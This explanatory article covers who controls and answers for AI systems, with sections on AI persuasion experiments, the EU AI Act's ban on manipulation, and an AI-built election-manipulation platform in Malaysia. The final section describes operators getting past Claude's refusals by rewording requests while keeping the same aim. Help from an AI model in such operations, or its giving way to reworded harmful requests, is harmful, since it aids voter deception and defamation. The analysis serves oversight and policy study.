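# Governing AI systems that can manipulate people, institutions and infrastructure, and deciding who controls them

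## Who makes, runs and answers for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the mix of laws, contracts, company policies and technical barriers that determines who may use an AI system, for what purpose, and who must answer for the harm it does. Much of the field deals with accidents and errors, but deliberate misuse is a harder problem. People have used AI systems to run covert political campaigns and to help attack water utilities, and whoever owns or controls a popular model can change what it tells millions of people. More than one organisation is usually involved in making and running an AI system, so working out who could have prevented such misuse starts with identifying them.

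The words "model" and "system" mean different things here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model in its glossary as a computer program, often produced by automated learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models plus the other parts that make them a usable product, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain content. The model and the system often come from different companies.

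### One request and the parties behind it

In a hypothetical case, a mayoral campaign rents a writing tool from a small software firm, and a campaign worker asks it for a short post about the closure of a local clinic.

A developer, not the software firm, trained the model inside the tool and set the model's built-in rules, such as which requests it should refuse. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limits and how they tend to fail, but not how others will use them. Still, a developer that sells access over the internet sees some of the traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of four large vendors as of May 2026 and found that all four identify the accounts they serve and meter usage per request. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers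 a zero-retention option. Developers can also intervene. Anthropic's published procedure escalates from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and then ending it.

Nearly all of this no longer applies if the developer publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer then can't see users' requests or suspend their accounts. Ansari cites experiments in which further training disabled a model's safety behaviour.

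Most small software firms run the model on machines rented from a cloud host such as Amazon or Google, which may sell several developers' models from one catalogue. The host sees which account is paying, how much it uses and which region serves it, and it can close the account. Whether it can also read the campaign worker's request depends on settings and contracts. Google monitors for abuse, but when a customer uses another developer's model on Google's service, the optional log of requests and responses goes into a database table that the customer owns. If the customer is the wrongdoer, it may hold the fullest record and have the most reason to delete it.

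The software firm is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the AI system for its own purposes (EU law says "deployer"). It shapes the tool largely through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every user's message and that users usually do not see. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recipe service whose system prompt asks for healthy recipes. A user who asks what to cook gets healthy recipes without learning why. Developers can also have their own instructions, which outrank the operator's, and each party generally sees only the instructions it wrote.

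Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information, covering 50 groups, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the hidden system prompt. All six produced more biased descriptions of people when the information was in the system prompt. The operator can rewrite that prompt at any time, block a user or withdraw the tool, but it cannot see the developer's instructions that sit above its own.

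The campaign worker, as the user, knows better than anyone what the post is for, but probably knows very little about how the model fails. The worker can decide not to publish, which helps guard against honest mistakes but fails when the campaign is dishonest, because the only person who knows the post's purpose has no wish to stop.

Next the post goes to a distribution platform, in this case a social network. Its operator sees the account, the device behind it, its posting times and any other accounts that behave suspiciously like it. The operator can label the post, show it to fewer people, delete it or close the account. It does not normally see the request that produced the text, and it cannot reliably tell from a few sentences which model, if any, wrote them.

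The last party is the resident who reads the post. Reed and colleagues call this party the recipient, someone who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. The resident sees some text and a profile picture and can ignore the post or report it, but would need to know about the parties further up the chain to complain to them.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this the "accountability horizon", a term from work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. A party can see little beyond its own contractual partners. The software firm knows its host and its customers, but it has no contract with the resident, and the developer may never have heard of the campaign.

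### Persuasion, manipulation and threats

How the campaign uses its tool matters as much as who supplied it. Suppose it uses a chatbot on its own website, under the candidate's name, to argue with visitors about the clinic using figures they can check. That is persuasion, which *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes as an open appeal to people's capacity for conscious deliberation.

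Now suppose the tool invents a nurse who lives two streets away. It gives her a face and a few years of posts about school fairs, then tells the neighbours in her name that she has seen the closure order. This is manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or getting round their judgment. The neighbours may think hard about what she says, but they are giving it the weight they would give a real local witness.

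In the third version, a resident receives a message warning that her employer will hear about her unpaid rent unless she stays home on polling day. This is coercion, which works by taking away her acceptable alternatives and doesn't have to deceive her.

Manipulation is harder to define than the examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sets out several rival definitions and no agreed one. One influential view equates manipulation with hidden influence. That fits the invented nurse well, but most people would also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though they are easy to notice. A chatbot labelled as working for the candidate could still manipulate a lonely visitor by playing on their fears.

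Another question is whether manipulation has to succeed to count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm in the process (an attempt to get round someone's reasoning) from the harm in the outcome (the person believes or does something against their interests as a result). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations and gave it only a covert goal in others, while a control group read information cards. The model could shift beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A regulator who measures the use of these techniques could therefore reach a different verdict on the same system from one who measures their effects.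 The EU's ban is closer to the second approach, since it requires actual or likely significant harm.

People who lie while using an AI system are only one source of the problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* also lists influence from developers, platform operators and advertisers, through contract terms, default settings and commercial incentives. A changed default can affect users without anyone posing as someone else.

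An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or politics, usually while hiding who is behind it. Two hundred invented residents working to a plan would qualify, but a single invented nurse would only be a deception. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires a coordinated campaign, false or knowingly distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. The wider definition suits AI better, because fake residents can also shape opinion with true statements. According to Hanhijärvi, networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools since at least 2022. The Russian-linked networks rely on tools from the open market, so commercial vendors have some chance of noticing and suspending them. Chinese-linked networks can also use domestic tools, which a suspension by an American vendor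 would not affect.

Some misuse of AI targets physical equipment rather than people's opinions. The computers that control equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines are called operational technology. A water utility typically has an office network for email and bills, and separate controllers that run the plant. An intruder in the office network can steal data, while one who reaches the controllers may be able to change the water that comes out of the tap. Such an attack involves no social network, and the customers it affects never see any output from the model.

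### Answering for a decision and paying for it

Bovens complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that "accountability" is a word nobody can be against, and it has grown vague as a result. Bovens narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, a particular body such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

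The last clause separates accountability from answerability. Suppose a developer's model has started giving strange political answers. If the company posts an explanation on its website and takes no questions, it has been transparent, but Bovens does not regard this as sufficient for accountability, because no particular forum is scrutinising the explanation. If a parliamentary committee can summon the company's executives and question them, the company is answerable. It becomes accountable once the committee, or someone who acts on the committee's findings, can impose consequences for a bad answer. These need not be fines. Bovens counts a forced resignation, and even the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. A real possibility of consequences is enough, even if no one imposes them.

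Accountability in this sense mostly comes after the event, although the prospect of it can change behaviour beforehand. Stopping something while it is happening requires stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a system or a decision. A body can have stop authority without being accountable for how it uses it. In the invented case, the cloud host could cut off the campaign's tool within minutes and might never have to explain why it did or did not.

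### Why responsibility spreads thin

Every party that could be blamed for the invented nurse has a defense that is at least half true. The developer built a general-purpose model and prohibited this use in its terms. The cloud host only rented out machines. The software firm offered a template for "local voices" and assumed that customers would fill it honestly. The campaign worker typed one line, and the tool wrote the rest. The social network carries far more posts than its staff could read.

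When many people each contribute a component to a system, the most visible cause of a harm is often steps removed from the decision that mattered. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) extended the analysis to machine learning. Building on a ready-made model adds more steps, because many people have already contributed to that model.

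Regulators usually turn to the business that put the system to use. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why that business may honestly not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. Suppliers may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the way the components interact, and so first appear in use. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this problem worse because the user sets the goal but the software selects the means. This can lead people to blame the machine, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet played a causal part but had no intent.

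Bovens identifies four ways round the problem within a single organisation. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or the person at the top, or any member, or it can judge each individual by what that individual did. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, though it presumably also needs the most evidence. In an AI supply chain, the forum first faces the difficulty of deciding which organisation to start with.

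*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would let liability for a failed layer fall on whoever controls it, even if the paperwork names someone else as owner of the finished product. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible, but would also hold its suppliers responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Both schemes are sensible, and both depend on whether an outsider can establish who controlled what at the time. Cooper and colleagues consider this tracing a solvable technical problem. Courts have begun to face it too. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a case that California has brought against OpenAI, in which the state has to apply, after the fact, laws written for human conduct to the behaviour of models.

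### Logs, licences, access controls and the trouble with all three

An audit log, one of three remedies that come up often, is a lasting record of what a system did, when and on whose instruction. Its keeper preserves it so that others can check it, and its usefulness depends heavily on how the keeper builds it.

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority that grants a licence to a developer, operator or auditor can also withdraw it.

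An access control is a rule or technical barrier that limits who may use a model and for what. It may be as simple as a password, or may involve a know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before serving them, as banks do.

Each of these strengthens somebody's control over AI, which creates a dilemma. Many people can misuse a system that is loosely controlled, but tightening control leaves it with a few people who can misuse it unchecked. In the extreme case, called concentrated control, one person or a small group can direct powerful AI and nobody can refuse or stop them.

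Ansari rates twenty measures that apply while a model is in use, such as request logging, output filters and account suspension, against different kinds of adversary. In Ansari's judgement, thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user, three against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that runs the model on its own infrastructure. Another researcher might rate a few measures differently, but the reason none is adequate in the last case is hard to dispute: almost every measure works only if whoever runs the platform cooperates. By the same reasoning, a company's filters and suspensions constrain its customers much more than the company itself.

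Publishing a model's parameters does not resolve the dilemma. Once they are public, nobody can recall the copies from a group that uses them to pose as residents or probe a water plant. But the copies are also safe from secret changes, whereas a company that hosts a model can change its answers for every user overnight by editing a system prompt.

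## A secret persuasion experiment on Reddit and the European ban on manipulative AI

The invented nurse has real counterparts. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The forum has about 3.8 million members, and the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

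The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds on a forum where they had asked for counterarguments. The model wrote the comments, and the researchers read each one to check that it was not harmful. They did not disclose that the comments were AI-generated. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they later told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

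Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing these identities is harder to defend than not disclosing the use of AI. A reader who doubts a statistic can look it up, but cannot check whether a stranger survived an assault, and most people would not ask. Like the invented nurse, the accounts manipulated people by claiming the credibility of real witnesses, even if their arguments were sound.

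The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them, as a planned disclosure step. The moderators told the forum's members in late April 2025. Reddit suspended the accounts.

The university had approved the project. After the moderators complained, an ethics commission of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. It replied that this was outside its purview, and that the study's insights were important and its risks, including trauma, were minimal. Retraction Watch also quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had seen.

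The university then changed its position. A spokesperson promised a detailed investigation and a critical look at how the university assesses such projects, and said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit had called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment" in a statement that Ho (2025) quoted. Reddit also announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

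The experiment never produced a result that others could rely on. The persuasion rates in the team's draft did not go through peer review, and the forum's measure of persuasion is weak. Members can award a "delta" for an argument that changes their view, but one reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article objected that people give deltas for arguments they merely find compelling. Nobody could check months later whether an opinion had stayed changed.

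Apparently only the university's reviewers could have stopped the experiment, because no other outsiders knew about it. The forum's moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but they did not know which ones were involved. Afterwards they could question the researchers, who asked for anonymity, but could impose little on them. The only formal sanction came from the university that had approved the study, and the researchers presumably kept the fullest record of the experiment. Less intrusive designs were available. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, and a moderator said the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first.

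### How far a conversation can move people

Controlled studies measure persuasion better, but in an artificial setting. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 UK adults to chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted ratings by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from a similar model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

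In a study that *Nature* published the same year, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support moved by about two to three points out of 100, and roughly a third of that shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). This is far less than 11.8 points, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Lin's team found larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest effect, Scientific American reported, was among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. This is probably because few people have a settled view on psychedelics policy, while almost everyone had one on Trump.

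None of this shows that AI persuades better than a capable person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. The gap shrank to 4.1 points after the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

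Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead and tied with the coached debaters.

The same team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A shift of 1.9 points months after a single conversation is notable, but it is far from lasting control over anyone's opinions. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

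### More claims, less accuracy

Personalisation made little difference in the *Science* experiments, although many people expect AI persuasion to work by tailoring each message to a psychological profile of its target. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversations and gained less than half a point on average. A plain instruction to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Instructions to use some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

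Further training also mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had refined them differently. The team also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the team sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can assemble the training data could do the same on their own hardware, where no developer could suspend their access.

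Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, but their claims tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with every setting tuned for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

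In one version of the experiment, researchers told a large Llama model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the audience does not notice the false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and run these systems than on the people who listen to them. The errors may also be politically lopsided. Lin's team instructed its chatbots to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates still made considerably more inaccurate claims in every country tested.

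### Petitions, donations and ordinary life

People who change their answer on a rating scale don't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults whether they would sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

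Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was close to zero. Arguing from information was one of the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator who wants turnout or donations may therefore not need to change anyone's opinion.

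Telling a model to manipulate people does not necessarily make it much more persuasive, either. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues ran, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Both versions persuaded people more than information cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. In the health conversations, however, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the other version did.

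All of these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them for their attention. The setting lacked most of what protects people from persuasion in ordinary life, including boredom, competing messages and the option of closing the window. Participants in the *Science* experiments could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they went on for seven on average. That suggests some real interest, though these people had already chosen to do a survey. The debaters were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor may well be more persuasive than either a debater or a machine.

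How many people a system reaches, and how often, probably matters more than a few points of extra persuasiveness. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day doesn't have to get strangers to reply, as a texting campaign does. The experiments provide very little evidence about what a slight, steady slant in such a chatbot would do over a year.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, and manipulation is the first on the list. Since 2 February 2025, the ban has applied to selling a system, putting it into service and using it. An authority must establish several things before it can find a breach. The wording below comes from a law firm's copy of the text, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The interpretation comes mostly from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial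 intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a technique that is either subliminal, meaning that it works beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The Commission suggests that failing to label a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something that never happened) may count as deceptive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank's analysis, concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". On that reading, a company could not defend itself by saying that its model had developed the behaviour in training.

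The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. Either is enough, so a failed attempt or an unplanned distortion can qualify. The behaviour can be one person's or a group's.

It has to do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The experiments provide limited evidence of this. A randomised trial can show that twenty more people in every hundred signed a petition, but it cannot identify which signers would otherwise not have signed. It also cannot show that their judgment was impaired, since a good argument can increase signatures too. An authority would need to examine the conversations.

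Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person manipulated or to someone else. If a chatbot tricks someone into refusing to evacuate and a rescuer dies as a result, the rescuer's death counts as significant harm.

Both the provider and the deployer are responsible for complying with the ban. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It may be the developer of the underlying model or a firm that builds a product on top of it. The European Commission expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. It also expects them to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, though a contract alone does not relieve them of responsibility. A deployer remains responsible even if the provider allowed the use.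 The ban also applies to systems released under open-source licences.

The maximum fine, the highest in the Act, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent it can fine its own public bodies.

One of the Act's two exclusions that matter for manipulation covers research. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission cites studies of how people respond to deceptive AI stimuli as an example of what remains lawful. The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Researchers must still obey data protection law, and the Commission expects them to meet recognised ethical standards.

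The other exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor can benefit from it. A government in the EU that ran covert persuasion purely as a national security operation would probably be outside the ban. The same system would fall under the Act if the government also used it for ordinary policing.

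### Three applications of the test

The Zurich accounts clearly used a deceptive technique, since they posted invented personal experiences, and they were meant to change minds. It is less clear that they distorted *behaviour*, because conceding a point on a forum is at most a very small decision. Harm is even more doubtful. The ethics commission judged the risks minimal, while Fiesler thought the discussion among forum members was itself evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University saw damage to the forum as a whole, because members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. The Act's reference to groups leaves room for that argument, but it would be an ambitious one for a first case.

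The researchers would have other defences. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act would apply to a Swiss university only if people in the EU used the system's output. The subreddit had 3.8 million members, so some people in the EU surely read the output, but an authority would have to treat reading as use. Most of the posting took place before the ban applied. The research exclusion also fits fairly well, provided the accounts existed only for the study. A marketing firm that ran identical accounts for a client today could rely only on the doubt about harm.

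An openly labelled campaign chatbot is an easier case. The European Commission puts lawful persuasion outside the ban, and a chatbot that argues from evidence under the candidate's name looks like lawful persuasion. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, both of the big 2025 studies found that such systems work mainly by making many factual claims and less by psychological manipulation. But voters learn from the label only who is speaking, and they are poor at spotting false claims. If the campaign knew that a third of its chatbot's claims were wrong and kept it running because it won votes, its conduct would start to look purposeful. Even then, an authority would have to explain why voting for one lawful candidate instead of another is a significant harm, and most would rightly hesitate. A chatbot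 that gave opposing voters the wrong polling date would be much easier to act against, since they would lose their vote.

The third example is a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. Suppose that when a user says goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely, or hints that it was about to share a secret. Akbulut and colleagues include both appeals to guilt and false urgency in their list of manipulative cues. The user stays for another half hour, which is a change in behaviour, and a company that measures time spent in the app will know that the trick works. Losing half an hour once is not significant harm, but a year of such evenings might be if the user stops sleeping properly or drops their friends. The harm builds up across hundreds of conversations, none of which would look serious if read on its own.

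This provider is in a weak position, because the technique is part of its own product. In its guidance on manipulative chatbots, the Commission asks for safe design, technical safeguards and user control before launch. If the users are children, or people whose disability makes them easier to exploit, the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) may fit better. It prohibits exploiting such vulnerabilities, with or without a deceptive technique, but has the same threshold of significant harm.

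### The dispute over significant harm

In all three examples harm is the hardest element to prove. Critics can object that the threshold is too high, because a test based on outcomes leaves out the harm in the process itself. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society. For example, a covert campaign that moves each of a million voters by two points could decide an election, even though it may not significantly harm any one of them. Critics can also object that the threshold is unclear. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* confirms that every application needs a case-by-case assessment, which gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to ship a feature.

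The first complaint has a reasonable answer, which is that without a harm threshold the ban would expose pushy salespeople and sentimental charity appeals to the largest fines in the Act and make regulators judge political speech. The Commission also wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly, because breaches interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines. The threshold is also lower than it first looks, since likely harm is enough and harm to a group counts. Manipulation below the threshold may still break consumer or data protection law, which applies alongside the Act.

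The answer to the second complaint is weaker. Vague standards usually become clearer as courts and regulators decide cases, but there were no such cases by early 2026. The prohibitions became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in another part of its series that no authority had announced any action under the prohibitions and that enforcement was scattered among many national bodies.

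The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. They argue that developers who test a model before release should also measure how often it tries to manipulate, because they can observe its behaviour at that stage, but most of the harm has yet to happen. Google DeepMind, where they work, reported results from such tests with its Gemini 3 Pro model. This is a sensible addition, but a low rate of manipulative cues would not prove that a model is harmless, because the cues are only loosely related to whether manipulation succeeds.

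Once a system is in use, enforcement depends heavily on someone noticing a breach. Anyone with grounds to suspect one can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can also open a case on its own initiative. Users of a companion app at least know which company to complain about, but the members of r/changemyview argued with invented people for four months without knowing there was anything to report.

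## A commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia

The Zurich researchers eventually told the moderators what they had done. A company that sells fake supporters has no reason to confess, so the people it deceives depend on somebody else noticing. In the case called GTG-84005, it was the developer of the AI model that noticed. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had removed an account whose users had built and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia, with the help of its model Claude. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.)

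Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and reported that the company sold access to it as a service. The operators presented it to outsiders as a tool for cyber defence and for countering disinformation, but described it more frankly in their own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

### Voter profiles, fake accounts, a news site and dossiers

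The operators loaded the platform with census data, election data and millions of voter records. They used these to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and to target divisions over race, religion and royalty. The deception was in what they built around this profiling. Profiling alone deceives nobody, and ordinary campaigns study constituencies too.

The platform controlled more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Each account imitated an ordinary user for a while before the operators used it, which made it harder for X to detect. Operators could use a dashboard to set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior government official. Anthropic could not verify these numbers,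 which came from the operators' own software, and the operators had good reason to overstate them because they were selling views.

The operators also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026. They copied articles from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under the names of invented reporters. They also published articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, such as Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the attribution so that the articles looked like independent Malaysian reporting.

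Finally, the operators produced dossiers, styled as intelligence reports, that accused an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations of wrongdoing. Anthropic states that the operators made up the allegations. Its published evidence is that Claude looked for corroboration and found none. That is a good reason to distrust the dossiers, but it does not by itself prove every claim in them false.

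### What Claude built and what it refused

Claude did skilled work on every part of the platform. It built the targeting system, the software that ran the fake accounts and helped them avoid detection, and the process for rewriting news. It also revised the dossiers. The operators made their dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Claude also refused, wholly or partly, at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operators bargained over the wording, settled on blander terms and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic has not published a count of the refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work Claude blocked.

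Something similar happened in another of the same report's nine influence cases. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources.

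This weakness is hard to remove because much of the software has honest uses. Companies manage many social media accounts at once, and pollsters map constituencies. A single request may look like routine programming, and its purpose may only become clear from its wording or from hundreds of other requests. Operators who learn which words trigger a refusal can leave them out and ask for the same software. The refusals probably slowed these operators, but Anthropic's internal detection systems led to the ban.

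Any code the operators saved before the ban presumably still runs, and they could use another developer's model to maintain it.

### Why a thousand accounts rated only Category Two

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale measures how far an operation's material travels, based mainly on how many platforms carry it and whether it has spread from the operators' own accounts to communities of real people.

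Category One material stays within one community on one platform. An operation that uses several platforms but has not reached real communities, like the Malaysian one, falls into Category Two. In Category Three, real audiences on several platforms have started to pick up the material. In Category Four, it crosses into other media, such as radio and newspapers. Category Five requires amplification by celebrities, and Category Six requires a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

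A thousand accounts therefore have little effect if no real people read what they post. Anthropic gave the same rating to a network that it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Most of the articles drew little response. The operator in the Central African Republic had only one Claude account, but Anthropic rated it Category Four because a real station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. Across its cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

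The Malaysian rating is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what an operation does once it goes live, and has to rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. The scale is also designed for material that starts without an audience, but the prime minister's account already had one. If the platform added a million fake views there, real followers saw a false measure of his popularity without any fake article having to spread. Category Two may therefore be too low for the inflated view counts, even if it is right for Malaysia Pulse.

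Reach is also a poor measure of the dossiers' harm. A false accusation can ruin someone if an employer or a prosecutor reads it, even if it never spreads on social media.

### More propaganda, and whether it changes minds

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes producing more propaganda from changing public opinion. AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns change what people think remains an open question. Some of the production is office work, and in one of DiResta's examples, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

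Investigators can establish what the platform produced by counting accounts, articles and languages. To establish whether it persuaded anyone, they would need to compare people who saw the material with a control group that did not, and nobody has published such a comparison for Malaysia. The persuasion experiments measured the effect of long conversations, so we can probably learn little from them about the effect of the Malaysian platform's inflated view counts and rewritten news, which people scroll past.

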